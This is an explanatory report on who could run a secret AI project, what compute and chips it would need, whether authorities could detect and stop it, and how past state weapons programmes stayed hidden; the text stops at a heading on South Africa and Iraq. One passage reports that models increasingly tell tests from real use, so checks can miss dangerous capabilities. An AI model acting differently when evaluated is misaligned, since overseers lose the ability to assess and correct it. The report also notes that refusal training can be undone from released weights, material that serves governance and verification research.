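# Secret AI projects: who could build a dangerous capability, who may, and whether anyone would stop them

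## What a secret AI project is and what would have to happen for it to be stopped

A secret AI project is an effort to develop artificial intelligence whose existence or real capability the people behind it hide from the public, regulators or other states. Most secrecy in the industry is ordinary commercial caution. Secrecy becomes a matter for governments when it covers a dangerous capability, meaning one that could cause mass harm if someone misused it or if nobody could control it. Examples include finding and exploiting software flaws at scale and helping to make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices with such weapons.

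People often assume that only a government or a military could build something of this kind in secret. That depends partly on how much money and computing hardware it takes. Whether anyone would stop the builder is a separate question, which depends in large part on law and politics.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Developers begin by collecting and cleaning a vast store of examples, much of it text from the internet. They then carry out the main training run, called pre-training. Specialised chips pass the examples through a neural network, a web of simple connected units, and training software adjusts the strengths of the connections, called the model weights, each time the network makes an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that pre-training takes tens or hundreds of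 thousands of chips running for weeks or months, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model.

Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training. They train it further on selected material and reward it for good answers, which takes less computing and more human labour than pre-training. Since early 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from this stage and from letting models work longer on each problem when someone uses them. This makes it harder to watch for danger, because a new capability can appear after pre-training, the largest and most conspicuous part of the work, is over.

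The developer then decides who can use the model. If anyone can download the weights, it is an open-weight model, and the developer can never recall it. Other developers keep the weights and sell access through their own servers. A model that its developer uses but has not released is an internal model.

Compute means computing work, or the chips that do it. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these figures, estimates that the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so developers have quite possibly done larger runs that outsiders have not been able to measure. Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute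 above which a duty or ban applies.

Chips vary in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match them. An H100 can do very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. On those assumptions, 100,000 H100s would need about five months for a run the size of Grok 4's.

### Three kinds of secrecy

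Secrets differ in how aware outsiders are that something is being kept from them. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010), a law review article on government secrets, builds on a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work but not what was said there, the secret is shallow, and she can ask about it. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, the secret is deep. Pozen instead treats depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it.

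An AI project is most secret when nobody outside it knows it exists. Someone then has to find a site, a purchase or a team before anyone can ask about the model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, therefore groups the search for covert projects separately from the monitoring of declared high-risk organisations.

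With a hidden capability, by contrast, everyone knows the developer and roughly what it is working on, but not how good its best internal model is. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* gives the example of an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition months before its public release. The AI Futures Project, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, guesses that three to nine months typically pass between the first appearance of a frontier capability and its announcement. At one level this is a shallow secret, since everybody assumes that AI companies have something better in-house. But Pozen points out that almost no secret is deep if one describes it generally enough. A much narrower fact, such as whether the unreleased model can break into a power grid's control systems, may be as deep a secret as any hidden site.

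The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so the developer's own checks can miss a dangerous capability. This is a borderline case, because a company that does not know about a capability is not withholding it. The company has a safety problem, which calls for different remedies than secrecy does.

Finally, a project may be known to its own government but to nobody else. The US Department of Defense runs such projects as special access programs. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) describes three levels of secrecy. Officials may admit that an acknowledged program exists. The existence of an unacknowledged program is classified, though Congress is still told about it. For a waived program, those told in Congress can be limited to eight senior members of the defense committees. By law, under section 119 of Title 10 of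 the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense may leave information out of reports to the committees but must give it to the chairman and ranking minority member of each. The same section bars the department from starting any special access program until 30 days after the committees are notified, and the waiver clause does not apply to that rule.

A project "known to its own government" can therefore be known to very few people in that government. The AI Futures Project points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. A private company's project could also move into this category if the company told only a president.

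### Who might try

Four kinds of actor might run a secret AI project. One is a state or its military, which can classify its work and pay for it with public funds.

Another is one of the handful of companies already at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025, five of the largest developers each used between about 0.6 million (SpaceXAI) and 1.7 million (OpenAI) H100-equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so other companies know at least how much computing power they use.

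An unknown but well-funded company can pay for chips and staff. A small group, from a few people to a few dozen, does not have that kind of money, so it would almost certainly have to start from a model that someone else had trained, either open-weight or stolen.

### The chain of conditions

Finding a project does not stop it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point about arms control in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to gain more from cheating than it will lose from the consequences. A year later he gave the problem its lasting name, "After detection—what?" *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts his argument that the other parties have to be "politically, legally and militarily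 in a position to react effectively", and that a violator may hope to discourage their reaction, get round it or absorb it.

For a secret AI project, Iklé's point comes down to four conditions, all of which must hold:

- **Notice (N):** someone outside the project learns of it, or of its real capability, in time.
- **Power (L):** an authority has the legal power to halt it.
- **Will (W):** that authority chooses to act.
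- **Effect (E):** the action works.

The chance that all four hold is a product of conditional probabilities, where the upright bar means "given that":

P(stopped) = P(N) × P(L | N) × P(W | N, L) × P(E | N, L, W)

Nobody has measured these probabilities, but suppose there is a 0.8 chance that someone notices the project, a 0.7 chance that an authority then has the power to act, a 0.6 chance that it uses that power, and a 0.9 chance that its action succeeds. Each step is more likely than not, yet 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.30, so the project is not stopped about seven times in ten. For a 90 per cent chance of stopping it, four equal probabilities would each have to be about 0.97.

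The arithmetic also gives an idea of where effort is most useful. In this example, perfect enforcement would raise the last factor from 0.9 to 1, but the total only to 0.34. Raising the authority's willingness to act from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise the total to 0.45.

The factors are conditional because the conditions affect one another. How a project comes to light may determine whether anyone acts on it. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to convince many of its allies of the "Yellow Rain" allegations, which accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons. A government that learns of an AI project through an intelligence source it cannot reveal may have the same trouble, whereas an engineer who brings documents to a newspaper both exposes the project and creates political pressure to act.

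*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term "breakout time" for how long a country would take to develop dangerous AI capabilities, probably in breach of an agreement or of monitoring. To stop a project in time, others must notice it early enough in that period to decide what to do and enforce the decision. Switching off a data centre during training prevents the model from existing. Once training is over, people can copy the weights, which are a file, so switching off the data centre a month later may only remove one place to run the model.

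A single chain understates the chance of stopping a project, since one authority may catch what another misses, but the gain from a second authority is smaller than it looks. Two wholly independent routes, each with a 0.30 chance of stopping the project, would give a combined chance of about 0.51. If both authorities rely on the same discovery, with probability 0.8, and only the later steps are independent, the combined chance is 0.49, and adding more authorities can never raise it above 0.8. Projects also end for reasons outside the formula, such as lack of money or technical failure, and some people will never start because they fear being caught.

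### Why the odds differ by actor

Legal power is the weak factor when a state runs the project. The officials in charge know everything about it from the start, but within the country only courts and legislators could overrule them, and they may be unaware of it. A foreign government may notice the project but have no lawful authority over it, so it can use only persuasion, pressure or force.

A leading company is in nearly the opposite position. Its existence is public and it falls under some government's jurisdiction, but that government may not learn of a dangerous capability, and its rules may not cover it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that the blurred line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" can let internal systems already in operational use escape legal duties entirely. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*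 (2026) adds that the regulatory frameworks it examines do not specify what developers must disclose about such systems. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour an international halt to frontier development, list as an open question whether a US president who wanted to stop AI development tomorrow could do so, and under what law. Their advice to settle such questions before an emergency is sound whether or not one shares their aim.

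A government may also be unwilling to stop a secret project if it counts on the company for economic or military advantage. The AI Futures Project predicts that company leaders would tell the president about the project early, so that a later whistleblower would look like a traitor.

An unknown company has fewer protectors, and a government that found one training a dangerous model would probably stop it before long, but finding it would be difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves on the order of a million unaccounted for. If those chips are comparable to H100s, they provide about as much computing power as one leading developer uses, though a single hidden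 owner is unlikely to have them all. According to the study, a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, though it might be possible.

A small group working from existing weights leaves much less to find, so notice is again the weakest factor. If its members have broken a law, the police have ample power over them and little reason to hold back. Effect is the next weakest factor, since seizing one computer achieves little if a copy of the weights exists elsewhere.

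### Being stopped and being prosecuted

A project can be shut down without a prosecution, or continue despite one. An authority with the right powers can order work to stop without accusing anyone of a crime. The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, for example, was not a criminal charge. To convict someone, a prosecutor must prove that a particular defendant did something that was a crime at the time. If building the model was lawful, there may be nothing to charge, however dangerous the result. Even when a court convicts an executive of lying to a regulator, or an engineer of stealing weights, the model may keep running in another country.

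The difference matters for deterrence. Iklé drew a similar distinction for states, between measures that only restore the position before a violation and measures that punish it. He expected restoration alone to deter little, because the cheat can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". A developer that expects nothing worse than an order to stop is in a similar position. It would lose the money it had spent but keep its staff, its chips and most of what it had learned.

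## What it takes to build a dangerous model and who has it

Who could afford to build a dangerous model, and how much they stand to lose if someone stops them, depends on what it costs to build. A handful of companies have the chips for the most expensive projects and hardly any government does, so the idea that only a government or a military has the resources is close to the reverse of the truth. Many more developers could afford cheaper projects, which may still be dangerous enough.

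The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names compute, algorithms and data as three inputs to progress at the frontier. A developer also needs electricity, money and skilled staff.

### One training run in figures

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days and gets 40 per cent of the 10¹⁵ operations a second that each chip can do. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

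100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

or about 60 per cent of the estimate for Grok 4.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole AI data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips. If the chips ran slightly below that limit, the site would need about 130 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes use.

A developer that rents the chips would need 216 million chip-hours. One-year contracts cost $2.35 per chip-hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), written for the chip-rental company Akash, gives a median on-demand price near $3.39. At those prices the run costs between $510 million and $730 million. The lower figure understates the cost, because a developer that signs a one-year contract pays for the whole year, or just over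 $2 billion. The higher figure assumes that chips are available on demand, but SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was sold out in early 2026.

Buying a data centre costs more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so a 130-megawatt site would cost around $5 billion before any training.

The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, out of total costs of roughly $9.7 billion, according to figures Epoch AI drew from press reports. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure for all purposes.

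The example also no longer represents the frontier. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest training runs in late 2026 use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Finishing one in 90 days would take about 1.6 million H100s, nearly as much computing power as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. A developer with newer chips would need fewer of them and less electricity, but would still spend billions of dollars.

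Electricity is a constraint mainly because it takes time to connect. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre. They found that doubling the price of power in the United States would cost the owner about $441 million over the life of the site, while a one-year delay would cost about $550 million. A typical US project takes 24 months from approval to running chips, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. OpenAI needed only 13 months for the 147-megawatt first phase of its site at Abilene, Texas.

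### Who owns the chips

The private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent by 2025, according to Epoch AI. Governments and universities kept buying, but the total computing capacity of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for private clusters.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest US technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 per cent of US economic output. They also report that Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that most of the world's AI computing power belongs to the "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centres, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

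In May 2026, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) put the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents. The five leading developers together used about 6 million at the end of 2025, so plenty of computing power lies outside the frontier companies. The 100,000 H100s in the worked example are 0.5 per cent of the total. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, has 850 megawatts of active capacity, enough for six sites of that size. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Broadcom shipped twenty times the example's computing power in Google's own chips in the third quarter of 2026.

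Government computers are small by comparison. The US Energy Department's national laboratories have the government's largest scientific computers. The department's flagship for nuclear weapons simulation, El Capitan, has about 44,000 accelerator chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. OpenAI used about forty times as much computing power at the end of 2025, and El Capitan is already needed for weapons simulation.

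Other governments own less AI computing power than their announcements suggest. About 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to what it calls "sovereign AI", investments that foreign governments support in their national interest, but Epoch AI finds that companies own most of these projects. Epoch AI's figures for China likewise cover purchases by Chinese companies, so they do not show that the Chinese state owns the chips. Any public count would miss classified machines, and Epoch AI can assign a significant minority of the world's AI computing power only to a mixed group of "other" owners. Still, a hidden cluster large enough to change this conclusion would need hundreds of thousands of chips from the usual suppliers.

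A state that wanted a frontier model soon would therefore have to get most of its computing from companies. It could buy chips and build its own site, which would probably take a year or two. It could rent computing, but the cloud company would know it had a very large customer, even if it did not know what the customer was doing. Or it could take over a company's data centres, or have the company do the work. That would be quickest, but it depends on the law and the company's cooperation, and a company may object to the terms, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

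### Where the chips come from

Specialists such as Nvidia design AI chips, as do companies such as Google that want chips for their own use. A fabrication plant, nearly always owned by TSMC in Taiwan, prints the circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In advanced packaging, a manufacturer then mounts the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which comes from three main suppliers. Other companies then build the finished chips into servers.

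Few firms work at each stage of making AI chips, and a shortage at any stage delays everyone. Packaging and memory, not the supply of processors, limited the output of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory now accounts for 63 per cent of an AI chip's component costs.

Money alone does not buy a secret project its own source of chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature. The project therefore has to get its chips from the existing supply chain, whether openly, through intermediaries or from smugglers.

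Control over chips is looser once they leave the factory. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* calls the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If an H100 and its share of a server cost roughly $35,000, that would be around 90,000 chips, nearly enough for the worked example, although they were presumably split among many buyers. China is also building its own chip supply chain. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that Zhipu AI (Z.ai) trained its open-weight model GLM-5 entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

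The chips need not all be in one place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that improvements in distributed training, which splits one run between several data centres, could let sites of about 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. Twenty such sites would have as many chips as the worked example, and each would draw only 6 or 7 megawatts. This is one reason they would rather track chips than look for secret data centres. Distributed training makes each site easier to hide, but it does not reduce the number of chips a project has to obtain.

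### People, data and ideas

Few people know how to build a frontier model, and most of them work for the leading companies. Barnett suggests that a government would find it hard to recruit the best researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. A company that already employs them does not have this problem. The shortage may ease as AI systems do more of the research, but the systems best able to do it are the same companies' strongest internal models.

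Data is less of a barrier, since anyone with enough storage and time can collect text from the internet. The leading companies have more of an advantage in post-training, because they have records of how customers use their models and can pay experts to write and grade difficult tasks.

A developer that is behind can close some of the gap by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling one of Anthropic's models. Several Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. If it does explain much of that progress, a project that relies on distillation can follow the leading developers but will struggle to overtake them.

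Research ideas spread easily, through papers, open-weight releases and people who change jobs. But the same idea may help a small developer much less than a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many efficiency improvements help mainly at large scale. Developers whose compute kept pace with the frontier gained a factor of tens of thousands from better algorithms, while smaller ones gained about as much as better hardware would have given them. The paper adds that developers short of compute may also find it harder to discover such improvements.

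### Proposals for a US national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that officials would be asking for something similar by about 2026 or 2027.

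In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that a national effort could bring forward the growth of training compute by about two years. That would be a large lead, but the estimate assumes that the government concentrates so much money and so many chips on one project that nobody could overlook it.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the obstacles. Harris and Harris spent a year on the question and interviewed more than 100 specialists, from AI researchers to former special forces operators. They favour much closer government involvement, and many of their strongest claims, such as that foreign spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading US AI company, rest on unnamed sources. Their practical objections are easier to check. US data centres depend on Chinese-made components, which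 an adversary could use for surveillance or sabotage. Most fabrication and packaging of AI chips happens in Taiwan. Many of the researchers the project would want are Chinese nationals. The project would also need a chain of command that stops one person or a small group from controlling the result.

Solving one of these problems can make another worse. The government could start soonest in existing data centres, but those have the suspect components and the weakest security. Harris and Harris want a new, secure site of about a gigawatt, but they say essential infrastructure has lead times of years. They also leave open whether the government should nationalise the AI companies or put them under contract. Either way, the project would depend on the industry for most of its expertise.

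AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how security rules could make an AI project hard to staff. A standard government background check can take months or years, and by one measure nearly half of the best AI researchers come from China. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told the magazine that engineers asked to move to rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research institute RAND, thought the problem was exaggerated, because the strictest rules need to apply only to the few people who work directly with the weights of the most advanced models.

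Nevo's point is a reason to think a well-guarded project is more feasible, but the proposals mostly describe a publicly known project with secret contents. To hide the project's existence too, the government would also have to explain why senior researchers had disappeared and why someone had placed a very large order for chips.

### Cheaper ways to reach a dangerous level

All of this concerns matching the frontier, which someone who wants a particular dangerous capability may not need to do. If a leading company's model can find and exploit software flaws at scale today, another developer could aim for the same level a year or two later, when it will cost less. Defenders may have improved by then, which may reduce the harm but would not necessarily make the capability safe.

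Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed for a given level of capability falls. A much-cited study by Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the pre-training compute needed fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025, including their post-training, and compares those that reached each level of capability with the least compute. The compute required fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are combined. The post forecasts a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

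If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of g each year, a model that first took C₀ to train would take C₀ / gᵗ after t years. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 160,000 H100s for 90 days, which costs $1.2 billion at the median rental price. The table shows what a final training run would need to reach the same level in later years.

| Annual fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years |
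|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 54,000 H100s, $390 million | 18,000 H100s, $130 million |
| 16-fold | 10,000 H100s, $74 million | 630 H100s, $5 million |
| 60-fold | 2,700 H100s, $20 million | 45 H100s, $0.3 million |

There are good reasons to distrust the bottom right-hand figure. The first model to reach a level is often wasteful, which makes its successors look better than they are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute and came out only a month later, but this doesn't mean that efficiency improves fivefold every month. Later developers may also have distilled earlier models, and a project without access to those models would not get the same saving. If large developers gain more from new algorithms than small ones do, the fastest rates will not apply to a secret project with a few dozen chips.

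The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster still, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that these figures are a poor guide to training costs because they also reflect cheaper hardware and changes in pricing, and because developers can spend extra compute in training to make a model cheaper to run.

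Even at the slowest rate in the table, the cost of the final run falls to $130 million in two years. Experiments and salaries would raise the total, perhaps to several times that, but many companies and most governments could afford it.

### Starting from someone else's model

Starting from an open-weight model costs even less, because it skips most of the training. Such models trail the best closed ones, whose weights the developer does not release, but estimates of the gap differ. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general index of capabilities. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, the leading Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months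 on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot tune a model to because they have never seen the questions.

For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a gap of four to seven months between leading open-weight models and the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months as of October 2026. Open-weight models can still do a lot despite this lag. The same page reports that one of them, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

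The gap may be growing again. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that tighter rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and better defences against distillation could widen it to nine months. People would then wait longer for the weights but would still get them. It would matter more if the companies that release the best open-weight models stopped releasing them, because anyone without a training budget would then have to steal weights or use old ones.

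Running the best open-weight models takes powerful hardware. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fill about 1.56 terabytes, and the model needs at least eight of Nvidia's high-end GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A small group could rent these chips or settle for a weaker model that runs on one. Using the models is cheap by comparison. One attempt at UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

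Adapting a model to a special task is also cheap. AI Central describes methods that adjust a small part of a model in hours on one high-end chip. UK AISI warns that people who have a model's weights can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. But adaptation cannot reliably give a model abilities far beyond those of the original, so how dangerous a group's adapted model is depends largely on the model that was released.

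Narrow models are an exception to the high cost of training from nothing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter (a single weight) and each item of data. Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9 trillion letters of genetic code:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is less than one per cent of the worked example, or about $5 million in rented chips. The developers excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data, a precaution the law may not require of everyone. A narrow biological model is still far from a weapon, which also requires laboratory skill, materials and testing. But a training-compute threshold set for frontier language models would not cover such a model.

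### Who can do what

| Actor | Match the frontier | Reach today's frontier level a year or two late | Adapt an open-weight model or train a narrow one |
|---|---|---|---|
| State or military | The United States and possibly China, with companies' chips and staff | Many states | Yes |
| Leading AI company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unknown, well-funded company | No | Probably | Yes |
| Small group | No | Only if costs fall at the fastest rates | Yes |

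China could possibly build a dangerous model, but its best models are months behind and its developers are short of advanced chips. Most other governments are much further from being able to build one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the United States hosts about 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI computing and the European Union less than 5 per cent. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major concentration of AI chips in operation.

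The entry for an unknown company is based partly on how Chinese developers have done. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, yet the best Chinese models trail the frontier by less than a year. But these firms had large engineering teams and may have benefited from distillation. A newcomer that had to hide its hiring and chip purchases would probably take longer to get that close.

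Companies already at the frontier could build frontier AI in secret, contrary to the claim that only governments or militaries could. They have the chips, the staff and an innocent reason for using both, so they could hide a capability without hiding the building where they develop it. The claim is more plausible for anyone else trying to match those companies, though a less ambitious project would not need a state's resources. Governments' advantage is legal, because they can classify the work, vet the people who do it and imprison them for talking about it.

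## How long earlier state programmes stayed secret

The five programmes described here stayed hidden from the public for three to 28 years. Rival governments usually found a serious clue within eight years, but then struggled to prove what they suspected.

### The Manhattan Project

The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942 to build an atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used the project's personnel records to show that it had 125,310 employees at its peak in 1944. He estimates that about 485,000 people worked on it before the war ended. The total is much higher than the peak because 17 to 20 per cent of construction workers at the two biggest sites left each month. The project cost $2 billion, a little under 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the war.

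Very few of these people knew what they were making. The Army divided the work so that each worker learned only what the job required. Congress approved the money without knowing its purpose, although officials briefed a few of its leaders in 1944. Harry Truman did not get a full briefing until he became president in April 1945.

Information about the Manhattan Project leaked often, but most Americans first heard of the project on 6 August 1945, the day of the attack on Hiroshima. According to the official history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), investigators handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, mostly through careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium 235. Investigators traced the sermons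 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Wellerstein told the radio station WQXR that in March 1944 a Cleveland Press reporter wrote about the closed town at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists were designing the bomb. He also calls the existence of an atomic weapon project something of an "open secret" in Washington, according to the History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*.

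The Soviet Union found out much earlier, partly because of the secrecy itself. In 1939 physicists in America and Britain agreed to stop publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers the bomb. According to Smyth's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused to join them, so papers kept appearing for about another year before they stopped. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on fission were no longer appearing. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, according to Scientific Russia's short profile of him, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

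Soviet spies supplied better evidence. Boris Merkulov reported to the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, that important data on the start of the American work had arrived in 1942 and 1943 (*Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, 1944). Moscow therefore knew of the project within about a year of its founding. American counter-intelligence investigated roughly 100 suspected cases of espionage but caught no spies at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*).

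### The Soviet biological weapons programme

When the Soviet Union signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in April 1972, it had already decided to break it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a top-secret 1971 edict that ordered the creation of a new organisation, Biopreparat, to apply genetic engineering to weapons. Officials presented Biopreparat as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and it did do civilian work. *Biological Weapons* (2000), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that this cover was so good because the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and research on treating an infection can help someone who wants to spread it.

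GAO estimates that the programme had about 50 institutes and 60,000 staff by the late 1980s. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the total at about 70,000, some 40,000 of them in Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, told Congress that more than 60,000 people took part and that he was responsible for about 32,000 of them (Alibek 1998, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*). All these figures come from Alibek, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the cost.

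Very few Soviet officials knew the full extent of the biological weapons programme. Zilinskas reports that it was classified more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal, and that probably only a few officers of the General Staff knew about it when it began. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions. They did hear about some of the military's plans from colleagues in uniform, at work or over a drink, which is how historians know about those plans.

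The first strong clue came from an accident in April 1979, when maintenance staff at a military plant in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter and anthrax spores escaped through a vent. At least 68 people died. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) uses declassified documents to trace how the news reached the West. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report in October 1979, and the CIA collected rumours from an émigré but found the evidence insufficient. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepts from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant.

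Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. US intelligence did not believe them, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, found the Soviet explanation plausible and told the Senate so as late as 1989. He changed his mind only after he visited Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993, saw tissue from the victims and plotted where they had been when the wind blew from the plant. US intelligence had been right, but it took 13 years to gather evidence that convinced him.

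The decisive evidence about the wider programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses Kremlin papers to trace the Soviet leaders' response. The British and American ambassadors protested in May 1990. A day later Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent President Gorbachev a highly selective history of the programme. In August the foreign minister still told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts toured some sites in January 1991, while Alibek and his colleagues hid what they could.

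Alibek defected in 1992, the year Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme existed and banned it. According to Zilinskas, no newspaper named Pasechnik until 1994, so many people outside government first heard his story about five years after the British and US governments did.

The Sverdlovsk accident had not stopped the work either. The Soviet Union replaced the lost capacity with a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could have made an estimated 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days. Americans first went inside it in 1995.

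### South Africa and Iraq

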